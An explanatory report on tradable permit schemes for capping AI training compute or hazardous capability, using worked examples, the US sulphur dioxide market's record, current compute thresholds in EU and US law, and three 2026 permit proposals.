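# Tradable permits for AI training compute and dangerous capabilities: whether they cut risk at least cost or move it elsewhere

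## What a tradable permit is and what it would cap in AI

A tradable permit is a right to use one unit of something a regulator has limited, and its holder may sell it. The total number of permits issued for a period is the cap. *Condensed Version of Marketable Permit Report*, Schwartz's study for a US federal advisory body, describes such markets in acid-rain pollution, lead in petrol, fish catches, radio spectrum and airport landing slots. No government runs one for artificial intelligence (AI), though several researchers have proposed it. A regulator would limit the total computing that developers may use to train models, or the total hazardous capability they may build, and developers would buy and sell shares of that total. Supporters expect the limit to hold at the lowest possible cost, while critics expect the activity and its danger to move to where the cap does not apply.

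### How a permit scheme works

The regulator first sets the total quantity allowed. It then distributes the permits by auction, by lottery or under a rule based on something like past use, and writes the rules for resale. At the end of the period, it compares each participant's use with the permits they hold.

Suppose a regulator issues 100 permits for one year, each allowing a fixed amount of training compute, and gives 50 to each of two developers. One needs only 30 and sells 20 to the other, which trains a model that uses 70. Both surrender permits for the compute they used, and the total is still 100. If the buyer had trained the same model without the extra permits, it would have been 20 short and owed a penalty. The cap holds only if the regulator can detect the shortfall and the penalty is larger than the price of the missing permits.

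Abatement is anything a developer does to need fewer permits, such as training a smaller model, training less often or finding a more efficient method. If the regulator required more permits per unit of compute for riskier training, adding safeguards would count as abatement too.

Auctioning permits rather than giving them away should not change a developer's decisions about training, because a developer that uses a free permit gives up the price it could have sold it for. Schwartz borrows the analogy of a ticket scalper, who charges the going price whether he bought the ticket or found it on the ground. The choice does change who gets the money. Free permits based on past use are a windfall for established firms, and newcomers then have to buy from competitors who have little reason to sell. New airlines have accused large carriers of hoarding landing slots in this way. In AI, the established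 firms would be the frontier developers, the few companies training models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Schwartz therefore recommends auctions.

He also recommends against calling permits property. A regulator may need to lower the cap later, and holders who believe they own a right will demand compensation. This matters more for AI than for most pollutants, because algorithms keep improving, so a fixed cap on computing would allow more capable models every year.

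### How permits differ from taxes, quotas, licences and credits

A tax fixes the price of an activity but not the quantity. If demand for AI doubles, developers under a tax train more and pay more. Under a cap, the permit price rises and the amount of training stays the same. Auctioning permits raises revenue, as a tax does, but Schwartz points out that the cap itself discourages the activity, and would do so equally if the regulator gave the permits away.

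A quota that firms cannot trade can produce the same total as tradable permits, but each firm must keep its own share, however badly that share fits its plans.

With an ordinary licence, by contrast, the regulator examines an applicant or a particular model and decides whether it is fit to proceed. Licensing bills for advanced AI follow this pattern. A licensing system need not limit how many applicants pass, and a firm can usually transfer its licence only by selling the business that goes with it. A tradable permit can be sold without the business, and the buyer does not have to show that its project is safe unless the scheme requires it.

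Credit schemes are the easiest to confuse with capped ones, since both involve trading. In a credit scheme the regulator sets a relative goal, such as no net loss of wetlands, rather than an absolute budget, and a builder who drains one wetland buys credits from someone who has restored another. The outcome depends on whether the seller would have done the same thing without the credits, which the regulator has to judge because nobody can observe it. An AI version might pay developers for training runs they say they have cancelled. A cap avoids that judgement because the regulator only has to count what developers used.

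### Why developers left alone take too much risk

A developer collects much of the gain from a more capable model but would bear only part of the harm if the model caused a disaster. For example, a hypothetical company worth $50 billion expects $1 billion in profit from a training run that has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, five times the profit. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its owners' expected loss is at most $0.5 billion, and they go ahead. Economists call the part of the cost that falls on other people an externality.

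Competition makes restraint harder still. A company that holds back alone gives up sales and remains exposed to whatever its rivals build.

The example depends heavily on the 1% figure, though. If the chance of disaster is one in 100,000, the expected damage falls to $5 million and the run is worth doing for everybody. Permits do not remove this uncertainty, because whoever sets the cap still has to estimate the chance of disaster.

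### What training compute is

Most proposals would count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to produce a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The similar term FLOPS means operations per second, which is a speed rather than the total counted here.

For the usual kind of language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

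training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct it takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Austria's regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

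One can also estimate the total from the hardware. A cluster of 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about 69 days to perform that many. European guidelines accept both methods and tolerate an error of 30%, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. An error of that size is harmless for a model far above or below a legal threshold, but it would matter more in a permit market, where a developer could save money on every unit it didn't report.

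Compute appeals to regulators for practical reasons. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name four:

- **Detectable.** Training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- **Excludable.** A supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas people can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models.
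- **Quantifiable.** Developers can measure and report computing, and outsiders can verify the reports.
- **Concentrated in supply.** A small number of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits.

For these reasons, compute is easy to police, but it may not track danger. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that some narrow models may acquire dangerous capabilities with little compute. Compute is a proxy, which regulators limit in place of the risk itself because they can count it.

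### Four points at which a cap could apply

A regulator could place the cap anywhere between the chip factory and the finished model.

| Point | What a permit would cover | Who would surrender it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | A new AI chip | Chipmaker | Chips already sold |
| Compute owned | Capacity in a data centre | Data-centre owner | What the owner does with the capacity |
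| Compute used in training | A number of FLOP | Developer | Capability gained with little compute |
| Capability reached | A level of measured hazard | Developer | Abilities that tests fail to reveal |

Choosing what to cap involves a trade-off between how easy it is to count and how closely it relates to the harm. A cap on chip production would be the simplest to check, because chipmakers are few and their output is physical, but it would also be the least targeted. Chips last for years, so limiting new ones slows the growth of the stock without limiting how much training is done on it. It also raises costs for hospitals and weather services that train nothing dangerous. A cap on chip ownership would cover the existing stock, and the international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss would help to enforce it, but it would still not distinguish training a new model from running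 an old one.

Permits for training compute come closer to the activity that worries regulators. They depend on reports from developers and cloud companies, a measure the same researchers consider, and on someone checking those reports. (The "compute caps" in their paper are something different: physical limits on how many chips one can link together, which would restrict the size of a single cluster and leave the total open.)

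Of the things a permit could cap, capability is the closest to the harm. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause very large damage, such as helping to make a biological weapon. But a permit needs a unit, and there is no agreed unit of dangerous capability. Two models that each give a weapon-maker modest help may not be equivalent to one that gives a lot. A developer also learns what its model can do only after training it, when it may already need permits it does not have.

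### Leakage and displacement of risk

Any cap will leave some activity uncovered. Leakage is the increase in uncapped activity caused by the cap, as a share of the cut made under it. If a national cap removes 100 units of training at home, and foreign developers respond by adding 30, leakage is 30%. Growth in foreign training that would have happened anyway does not count.

Displacement of risk is broader than leakage across a border, because it covers any movement of risk to another place, firm, method or time that offsets the cut. Without moving its training abroad, a developer short of permits might wait a year to train, or it might use distillation, which means training its model on another model's outputs to gain capability with less compute.

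The two measures can also give conflicting results for the same event. Suppose the 30 foreign units come from developers with weak safeguards, and each carries four times the risk of a unit removed at home. Leakage is still 30%, but the cap has removed 100 units of risk at home and added 120 abroad. Leaked compute alone is therefore not enough to judge a cap on AI.

### What the law does with compute in late 2026

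Existing laws use compute as a tripwire. Crossing a threshold brings duties, and no law limits the total.

The European Union sets two thresholds for training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, compute above 10²³ FLOP helps to identify a general-purpose model, provided the model can generate text, speech, images or video. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose a systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the provider may contest this with evidence about what the model can do. Otherwise the provider must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure.

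Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An amendment in July 2026 postponed many other parts of the Act but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

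Two American state laws set a higher threshold than the European one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, put it at 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, used the same number. Both mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Llama 3 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the European threshold but below the American one.

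All these thresholds apply to each model separately. A developer could train ten models at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each without triggering the EU's presumption of systemic risk, although together they would take more than twice the compute of Llama 3 405B. It could also train ten models far above the threshold, so long as it met the duties for each. A permit scheme would instead cap total compute, and both programmes would count towards that cap.

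### Compute futures are a different market

Traders have also been building a market in compute itself, and its vocabulary can cause confusion. In August 2026 CME Group (2026), the Chicago exchange operator, announced futures on the rental price of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200. Each contract represents a month's rent. CME planned to launch them on 5 October, subject to regulatory review.

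That trading did not begin. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US derivatives, explained its doubts in *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026): buyers and sellers mostly agree prices in private, a few dominant firms may be able to manipulate them, and the hourly price of a given chip can vary widely between providers and regions. The review of CME's contracts now runs to 8 January 2027. In Europe, futures on four Nvidia chips began trading on 3 December 2026 on a venue that the Cypriot securities regulator supervises, according to the company release *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026). These may not have been the first product of their kind. CME's chief executive had complained in August that the prediction market Kalshi already offered something similar, as Bautzer (2026) reported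 in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*.

A compute future is a contract used to bet on changes in the rental price of compute or insure against them. If a company locks in $3 an hour and the price later rises to $4, it receives the $1 an hour difference in cash. The contract gives it no right to train models, and companies without one can still train as much as they can afford. If the contracts work as their sellers hope, they will make data centres easier to finance, which will probably increase the supply of compute.

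Only some of the CFTC's worries would carry over to a permit market. A regulator can make all permits identical, which removes the problem of comparing one provider's chip-hours with another's. Preventing a few large firms from setting the price would be harder, because a small number of frontier developers would need most of the permits.

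## The argument that trading meets a cap at the lowest cost

When a government limits an activity, some firms can cut back much more cheaply than others, but the regulator seldom knows which ones. Economists argue that if firms can trade permits, those with low costs will do most of the cutting because it pays them to. The country then meets the limit for less money than if every firm had to cut by the same amount.

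### From Coase to Montgomery

The argument grew out of work on property rights. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that if people could bargain without cost, a right would end up with whoever valued it most, no matter who held it first. His examples included a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. The factories and residents who share a city's air cannot settle their dispute as two neighbours can, so Thomas Crocker, writing about air pollution in 1966, and John Dales, writing about water in 1968, proposed fixing the total amount of waste and making the rights to discharge it tradable.

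Other economists of the time preferred a tax on pollution. *Efficiency without optimality*, a history of the two approaches, recounts how quickly theorists showed that both keep costs down. William Baumol and Wallace Oates showed this for a uniform tax in 1971, and Montgomery showed it for permits a year later in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*. Both proofs take the pollution target as given, so they show that firms will reach it cheaply but not whether it is the right target.

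Montgomery started from a problem that Kenneth Arrow had raised. Arrow showed that markets could in principle deal with pollution if every harm were a separate commodity, defined by its type, who caused it and who suffered it. But each of those markets would have one buyer and one seller, with no competition to settle a price. An ordinary permit scheme avoids this problem by treating every unit as the same, whoever uses it. The market then has many possible traders, but the permits don't reflect who causes the harm or who suffers it.

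### Why marginal costs end up equal

A developer's marginal abatement cost is what it pays or gives up to cut one more unit. This cost normally rises as the cuts get deeper, because the developer drops its least valuable training first.

Suppose permits sell for $18 million per unit of training compute. A developer that can cut another unit for $12 million gains $6 million by doing so, since it then has one more permit to sell or one fewer to buy. It should keep cutting until cutting the next unit would cost $18 million. If cutting its last unit cost $25 million, it has cut too far and should have bought a permit instead.

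The same reasoning in symbols covers any developer. Let *u* be the compute it would use if there were no cap, *a* the permits it receives free, *q* the amount it cuts, *C(q)* the cost of cutting that much, and *p* the permit price. Its total cost is then:

total cost = C(q) + p × (u − q − a)

The second term is what it spends on permits, or earns from them if the figure is negative. Cutting one more unit adds the marginal cost, C′(q), to the first term and subtracts *p* from the second. Total cost is therefore lowest where C′(q) = p.

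Every developer faces the same price, so they all stop cutting at the same marginal cost, which makes the total cost as low as it can be. If one developer cut one unit less, it would save at most $18 million, and the developer that took over that unit would pay at least $18 million, so the swap could not reduce the total. If marginal costs differed, moving a unit of cutting from the developer with the higher marginal cost to the one with the lower would save money.

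Nobody has to order these swaps, because both sides gain from them. The seller receives more than the permit was worth to the seller, and the buyer pays less than it is worth to the buyer (Tietenberg 2003).

### Three developers and a cap of 90

Three hypothetical developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, would each use 40 units of training compute without a cap, or 120 in all. A regulator caps the total at 90 and gives each developer 30 permits, so together they must cut 30 units.

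Cutting *q* units costs a developer ½ × c × q², in millions of dollars, so the marginal cost is c × q. The number *c* is 1 for Alder, 2 for Birch and 6 for Cedar. Alder might have several speculative projects that it can easily drop, while Cedar might have promised its customers a model that needs nearly all of its planned compute.

If the developers cannot trade, each cuts 10 units. Alder pays $50 million, Birch $100 million and Cedar $300 million, for a total of $450 million. Their marginal costs are then $10 million, $20 million and $60 million per unit, so the total would fall considerably if Alder cut more and Cedar less.

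If they can trade, each cuts until c × q equals the price, which means cutting p ÷ c units. The three cuts have to add up to 30:

p + p/2 + p/6 = 30, so p = 18

Alder cuts 18 units, Birch 9 and Cedar 3. Alder now needs only 22 permits and sells 8, of which Birch buys 1 and Cedar 7.

| Developer | Cost of an equal cut of 10 | Cut with trade | Cost of that cut | Permits traded | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
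| Alder | 50 | 18 | 162 | Sells 8 for 144 | 18 |
| Birch | 100 | 9 | 81 | Buys 1 for 18 | 99 |
| Cedar | 300 | 3 | 27 | Buys 7 for 126 | 153 |
| Total | 450 | 30 | 270 | | 270 |

*All costs are in millions of dollars.*

Trading lowers the total cost from $450 million to $270 million, a saving of 40%, and leaves every developer better off. Any other division of the 30 units would cost more. For example, if Alder cut 17 units and Birch 10, the total would be $271.5 million.

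A regulator that knew all three values of *c* could order cuts of 18, 9 and 3. But it would have to get those values from the developers, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its costs in the hope of a smaller cut. In a permit market, the regulator does not need to know the values.

Trading also rewards a developer for finding cheaper ways to cut. Under the equal rule, Alder gains nothing by cutting more than 10 units, but with trading, each further unit it cuts frees a permit it can sell for $18 million. But in AI, the cheapest way to cut may be an algorithm that produces an equally capable model with less compute, and a rival can then buy the inventor's spare permits and use them to train its own model.

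### Who gets the permits and who does the cutting

The number of free permits, *a* in the cost formula, changes how much a developer pays but not the point at which it should stop cutting. Suppose the regulator gives Alder 10 permits and the other two 40 each. The price is still $18 million, and the cuts are still 18, 9 and 3. Alder must now buy 12 permits for $216 million, which brings its final cost to $378 million. Birch sells 9 permits for a net gain of $81 million, and Cedar sells 3 for a net gain of $27 million. The combined cost to the three developers is still $270 million.

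Hahn and Stavins (2011), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property. It is politically useful because a government can hand out permits to win support for a scheme without loosening the cap or making it more expensive to meet. The American government did this in the sulphur dioxide market, according to Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*. A review of American trading schemes by the climate policy group C2ES, *Emissions Trading in the U.S.*, also concluded that the method of allocation affects fairness but generally does not reduce the savings from trading.

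Alder's bill still differs by $360 million between the two allocations, twice what trading saves all three developers together. AI companies would probably lobby harder over the allocation than over the cap.

Independence also requires that developers cannot get more free permits later by changing what they do now. The sulphur scheme based its allocations on the fuel that plants had burned in 1985–87, so no utility could get a larger share by burning more coal afterwards. If an AI regulator based next year's permits on this year's compute, developers would have a reason to train more now. They would have the same reason before any scheme existed if they expected one that rewarded past use.

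A cap also adds to the discouraging effect that taxes have on work, because it raises the price of the capped product and so reduces what wages will buy. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) cites research that puts this hidden cost of the sulphur cap at about the same size as the savings from trading. The government could have avoided most of it by auctioning the permits and using the money to cut taxes on labour. So the choice between free permits and an auction may not affect who abates, but it can affect what the policy costs the country.

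### The conditions behind the result

The cap has to bind. With a cap of 120 or more, the three developers would train as planned and a permit would be worth nothing. A cap that binds at first can stop binding, for example if investment in AI collapses.

The regulator has to count units accurately, because in the example each unit a developer hides saves the developer $18 million and pushes the real total above the cap.

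The theory assumes many traders, none large enough to influence the price. This assumption does not hold in frontier AI, or in the example, where Alder is the only seller and could raise the price by offering fewer permits.

Finding a partner and agreeing a contract has to be cheap. Birch gains only $1 million from trading, so a legal bill of $2 million would keep it out of the market. Birch would then cut 10 units by itself, Alder and Cedar would divide the other 20 between them, and the total cost would rise only slightly, to about $271.4 million. High transaction costs do more damage when they stop large trades, such as Cedar's.

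The harm has to depend only on the total, so that moving a unit of compute from Alder to Cedar makes no difference to anyone else. If Cedar has weaker safeguards, the same 90 units carry more risk after the trade. For pollution, Montgomery proposed a separate licence for each place that a firm's emissions reach. This is more exact, but a firm may have to trade in many small markets at once. He also found that if location matters and the regulator issues plain emission permits instead, whether trade reaches the cheapest outcome can depend on the initial allocation.

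The argument also requires that firms want to minimise their costs and can cut compute in small steps, though these conditions usually go unstated. Compute is fairly divisible, because developers can train a somewhat smaller model or use less data. But if a model slightly behind the leader is worth almost nothing to its developer, the developer may do best to either run the whole project or cancel it, in which case its marginal cost will not match the permit price.

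### The sulphur dioxide market

Evidence of how trading works in practice has to come from other industries. The American market in sulphur dioxide permits, which Congress created in 1990, has one of the longest records. Sulphur dioxide is a gas from coal-fired power plants that causes acid rain. Each permit, or "allowance", let a plant emit one ton of it.

The first phase began in 1995 and covered the 263 dirtiest generating units, which belonged to 61 utilities according to the magazine *Choices*. In 2000 the scheme expanded to about 3,200 units under a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, around half the 1980 level. Utilities received nearly all their allowances free and could save unused ones for later years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held back 2.8% of allowances for an annual auction, partly to ensure that new plants could buy some. The agency returned the proceeds to the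 utilities (Ellerman 2003, *Ex Post Evaluation of Tradable Permits*).

The scheme was close to the textbook model of permit trading in several respects. Instruments in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and a plant without enough allowances owed a fine of $2,000 for each ton it had not covered. Allowances sold for between $65 and a little over $200 from 1996 to 2002, so cheating made no sense if there was any real chance of detection. Schmalensee and Stavins put compliance at nearly 100%.

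The instruments also mattered for the cap. Carlson and colleagues report that in 1995 they recorded about 7% more sulphur dioxide than engineers had estimated from fuel use. Under the later cap of 8.95 million tons, an undercount of that size would have allowed more than 600,000 extra tons a year. European guidelines allow an error more than four times as large in estimates of training compute.

Emissions from power plants fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 million tons to 10.2 million, while electricity generated from coal rose by 25%. Annual emissions reached the long-term goal of 8.95 million tons in 2007.

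The target was much less of a success than the method of reaching it. Nobody had a credible estimate of the benefits in 1990, so Congress set the target at roughly the point where officials expected costs to start rising steeply. Researchers later found that the gas forms fine particles that kill people. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion a year in benefits, against $0.5 billion to $2 billion in costs, which means the cap was almost certainly too loose.

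The 1990 law gave the EPA no power to tighten the sulphur cap. The agency tried to tighten it through a separate rule, but a court struck that rule down in 2008, and the replacement rule sharply restricted trading between states. By then other regulations were forcing the cuts, and in the 2012 auction an allowance sold for 56 cents. Whoever sets a cap on AI training will know even less about its benefits than Congress knew about those of the sulphur cap, so the power to change the cap is probably worth more than setting it at the right level initially.

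### How much trading saved

Any estimate of the savings from trading requires a guess about what the government would have done otherwise. Schmalensee and Stavins report savings of 15% to 90%, depending on the period and the alternative policy assumed. Ellerman concedes that such figures are subjective, because they depend on how inefficient one assumes that alternative to be.

Carlson and colleagues compared trading with two alternatives. The first was a uniform standard, which limits the sulphur each plant may emit per unit of fuel burned but lets the plant decide how to comply. The second would have forced plants to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from chimney gas. The researchers estimated cost curves for more than 700 generating units from 1985–94 data, then calculated the cheapest way to meet the cap in 2010. They put the annual cost at $1.04 billion with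 ideal trading, $1.82 billion under the uniform standard and $2.6 billion with forced scrubbers.

Ellerman and colleagues reached a higher figure in *Markets for Clean Air* (2000). However, both teams were forecasting the second phase and assumed that the market would work well. In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) used the choices that 761 units actually made in 2002 and found a much smaller saving.

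| Estimate | Alternative | Period | Annual saving (1995 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and colleagues | Uniform standard | First phase | $250 million |
| Ellerman's team (2000) | Uniform standard | First phase | $360 million |
| Carlson and colleagues | Uniform standard | Second phase | $784 million |
| Ellerman's team (2000) | Uniform standard | Second phase | $1.92 billion |
| Carlson and colleagues | Forced scrubbers | Second phase | Almost $1.6 billion |
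| Chan and colleagues (2017) | Uniform standard | 2002 only | About $200 million |

The 2017 figure is a lower bound. In 2002 the units in the study emitted 40% more than their allocation for that year, partly by using allowances saved earlier, so the uniform standard in the comparison was lenient and cheap to meet. The calculation also leaves out what utilities gained from choosing when to cut emissions. It covers only compliance costs, not the health damage from trades that moved emissions towards more densely populated parts of the country.

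The market may have saved nothing in its first two years. Carlson and colleagues estimate that utilities spent $832 million in 1995, compared with $802 million under the uniform standard and $552 million for the cheapest way of reaching the same emissions. In *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012) put spending at 51% above the cheapest outcome in 1995 and 59% above it in 1996.

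They and other researchers blame the utilities' inexperience and how states regulated them. Some states approved spending on scrubbers in advance, to protect miners of high-sulphur coal, but left it unclear whether a utility could recover the cost of allowances from its customers. Part of the excess may also come from the model itself, which ignores the expense of ending old fuel contracts.

Ellerman judges the market more favorably. A single price had prevailed since the middle of 1994, which gave every utility the same figure to compare with its own costs. But a single price is limited evidence that trading minimized costs, because it reflects only the firms that trade. In 1995 the price of about $90 was close to the $101 that Carlson and colleagues calculated for an ideal market, even though many utilities had stayed out. Ellerman's data for 1999 and 2000 are more persuasive. By then few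 of the units he studied were emitting at the rate their own allocation implied, and the average gap was about half of the mean emission rate. Utilities had evidently taken several years to learn to use the market.

AI developers would bring some advantages to such a market. No state commission sets their prices, and they already buy and sell computing capacity. But a frontier model can be out of date within a year, so several generations of models would be obsolete before a market that took as long to mature as this one did was working well.

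### Cheap coal and the credit for low costs

The sulphur market's reputation rests partly on a flawed comparison between predicted and actual allowance prices. In 1990 industry warned that an allowance might cost $1,500. When the price turned out to be about $100, the head of the EPA and the chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers both presented the low price as a success for trading.

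Most of that fall had other causes. Congress had deregulated freight railways in 1976 and 1980, and the average cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power plants in the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. For some plants, low-sulphur coal became cheaper even without a sulphur law. Emissions at the plants the market later covered were falling before it opened. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the cuts in the early years to the railways and two-thirds to the programme.

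Carlson and colleagues estimated that, for a typical unit in the first phase, cheaper fuel cut the marginal cost of removing a ton by about $200 between 1985 and 1995, and better technology cut it by another $50. They also recalculated the total cost for 2010 using the coal prices and technology of 1989. The total rose from $1.04 billion to $1.90 billion with trading, and from $1.82 billion to $2.67 billion under the uniform standard. Cheaper coal and new technology therefore saved about $0.85 billion under either policy, and trading saved close to $0.8 billion with or without them.

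Supporters of permits could easily make the same mistake with AI. Training methods improve every year whatever regulators do. If permits turned out to be cheap, supporters might credit trading for savings that developers would have made under any kind of limit.

But a rule that forced every plant to install a scrubber would have stopped utilities from taking advantage of the cheap coal. Carlson and colleagues add that some methods of blending coals might not have developed under a uniform standard, because plants that relied on blending alone were often slightly over the limit and needed a few allowances. Their estimate of the savings from trading may therefore be too low.

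But about half of the $1.6 billion advantage over forced scrubbers came from letting each plant choose how to comply, which the uniform standard would also have done. Only the other half required a market. A fixed compute quota would also let each AI developer choose how to comply, whether by shrinking its models, training less often or improving its algorithms. Trading can add at most the saving from moving cuts between developers.

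## Permit schemes proposed for AI

Three proposals from 2026 would create permit markets for AI, each with a different cap. Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February, would limit the compute used in the riskiest training runs. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) would limit the electricity that companies use to answer customers' requests and would not cap training. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July, countries sign a treaty that limits how fast they add AI chips and robots.

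| | Christoph | Bornstein and Bedi | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cap limits | Compute for high-stakes training runs | Electricity for serving customers | Growth in AI chips and robots |
| Who needs permits | Developers of those runs | Companies above a set number of FLOP | Firms adding chips or robots |
| First allocation | Auction | Free, by formula | Auction |
| Enforcement | Random audits, escalating penalties | Harsh penalties | Registration and inspection of chip factories, buyers and data centres |
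| Main aim | Make safety work pay | Cut emissions, help smaller companies | Avoid a race to superintelligence and soften economic upheaval |
| What stays outside | Runs below the threshold | All training | Phones and laptops, at least at first |

### A cap on high-stakes training

Under Christoph's scheme, a regulator would use compute and signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes. It would then cap the total compute for those runs over a period and auction the permits, which developers could resell. The number of permits a run needs would depend on its size and on a risk weight, a multiplier that reflects independent evaluations of the developer's safeguards and of how easily people could misuse the model:

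permits needed = compute used × risk weight

Suppose a run uses 10 units of compute and a permit costs $18 million, as in the earlier example. The developer needs 15 permits with a weight of 1.5, and 8 with a weight of 0.8. The lower weight saves it $126 million, so it gains if the safeguards needed to earn that weight cost less. Permits appeal to Christoph mainly because they would make spending on safety save companies money, whereas companies now decide largely for themselves how much to spend.

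He would count compute because cloud providers already log and bill for it, whereas rating a model's abilities takes subjective judgement. But the risk weights also require such judgement, because evaluators have to rate each project, ideally before training starts, so that the developer knows how many permits it needs.

The weights also loosen the limit on compute itself. If the regulator sells 90 permits and every developer has a weight of 0.8, together they can use 112.5 units of compute. This is meant to reward safer training, but it holds total risk down only if the weights are right.

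Christoph acknowledges the scheme's weaknesses. He writes that compute is not the same as harm, so permits would have to work alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses of AI. Carbon markets took years to get right, with too many permits at first and offsets of doubtful value. Regulators would struggle to define a high-stakes training run, and developers might split their work into pieces that each fall below the threshold. Governments could also use the monitoring to spy on private companies.

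He thinks regulators can manage these problems, as they do in banking, where banks must hold more capital against riskier assets (though low risk weights on mortgage securities encouraged banks to buy large amounts of them before the 2008 crisis). He concludes that imperfect pricing is better than none, and his main evidence is that emissions under the European carbon market have fallen by about 47%. As with sulphur, though, the market may have caused only part of the fall.

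The auction money would pay for auditors, evaluation facilities and other safety work in countries that lack them. Most countries depend on a few others for chips and cloud computing, and Christoph hopes this spending would give them more influence over AI. Groups of countries could also recognise each other's audits, so that developers would not have to repeat them. But the revenue would initially belong to whichever governments held the auctions, probably those of the countries where frontier developers work, and their legislatures would have to agree to send it abroad.

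Christoph gives no figures for the cap, the threshold, the range of weights or the penalties, so it is too early to estimate what his scheme would cost or how much risk it would remove.

### A cap on electricity for inference

Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average request takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. They estimate that OpenAI handles 2.5 billion requests a day, which comes to roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, about 19 times the compute used to train Llama 3 405B. They put the resulting emissions at around 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day.

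They chose inference partly for this reason and partly because they fear that a cap on all development would damage research. They also want to help small companies, which cannot afford as many chips as the leaders but could earn money by selling spare permits.

Each permit would cover an amount of electricity. Companies above a certain size would receive permits free, which the two researchers hope will discourage them from moving abroad, and could sell them or save them for later years. The formula for each company's share comes from carbon markets:

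permits = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the amount of computing the company does, perhaps averaged over two years. The benchmark is the amount of electricity a unit of computing should use. Some carbon markets base their benchmarks on the most efficient tenth of producers. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator could raise it for a company that uses clean energy, or lower it for one that uses fossil fuels, broke the previous year's rules or acted as a monopolist.

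Suppose two companies each do 100 units of computing, the benchmark is 0.9 units of electricity per unit of computing, and the assistance factor is 1. Both receive 90 permits. The less efficient company uses 1 unit of electricity per unit of computing, so it needs 100 permits and must buy 10. The more efficient company uses 0.6, so it needs 60 and can sell 30.

The formula rewards efficiency but does not fix the total number of permits. If both companies double their computing, they eventually receive 360 permits between them instead of 180. To keep electricity use constant while computing doubled every year, the regulator would have to halve the benchmark every year. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and say that this will reduce the number of FLOP. But if a company's own efficiency improves as fast as the benchmark falls, its permits still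 cover the same amount of computing.

Tying permits to recent output also violates the independence property. With a two-year average, a company exactly as efficient as the benchmark would recover about one permit over the next two years for every permit it used, so it would have little reason to cut back.

### What the proof about inference assumes

Bornstein and Bedi also offer a proof that companies would do less computing under their scheme. Let *x* be the computing a company does in a year, *a* the cost of each unit, and *k* a positive number that determines how quickly a model's errors shrink as computing increases. Without a scheme, the company chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

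−1/xᵏ − a × x

The first term is the cost of the model's errors and the second is the bill for computing. The best choice is:

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Under the scheme, every unit of computing also uses up a permit that the company could have sold for *b*. The cost of a unit is therefore *a* + *b*, and the best choice becomes:

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is smaller whenever *b* is positive. For example, if *k* is 1 and *a* and *b* are both 0.01, the company cuts its computing from 10 units to about 7.1.

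The algebra is correct, but the result depends on assuming that permits sell at a fixed price above zero. Suppose all companies are identical and each receives permits for 10 units. At the assumed price, each would want to use 7.1 units and sell the rest, but none would want to buy. The price would fall to zero and every company would go back to using 10 units. Computing falls only if the cap is below what companies would otherwise use, and a tax of *b* per unit would reduce it by the same amount.

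The proof also treats each company's allowance as fixed, although the formula ties it to output. It covers a single year, so companies cannot save permits for later. Because it holds efficiency fixed, a company can use less electricity only by doing less computing, and the proof does not show that the scheme would encourage the innovation its designers want.

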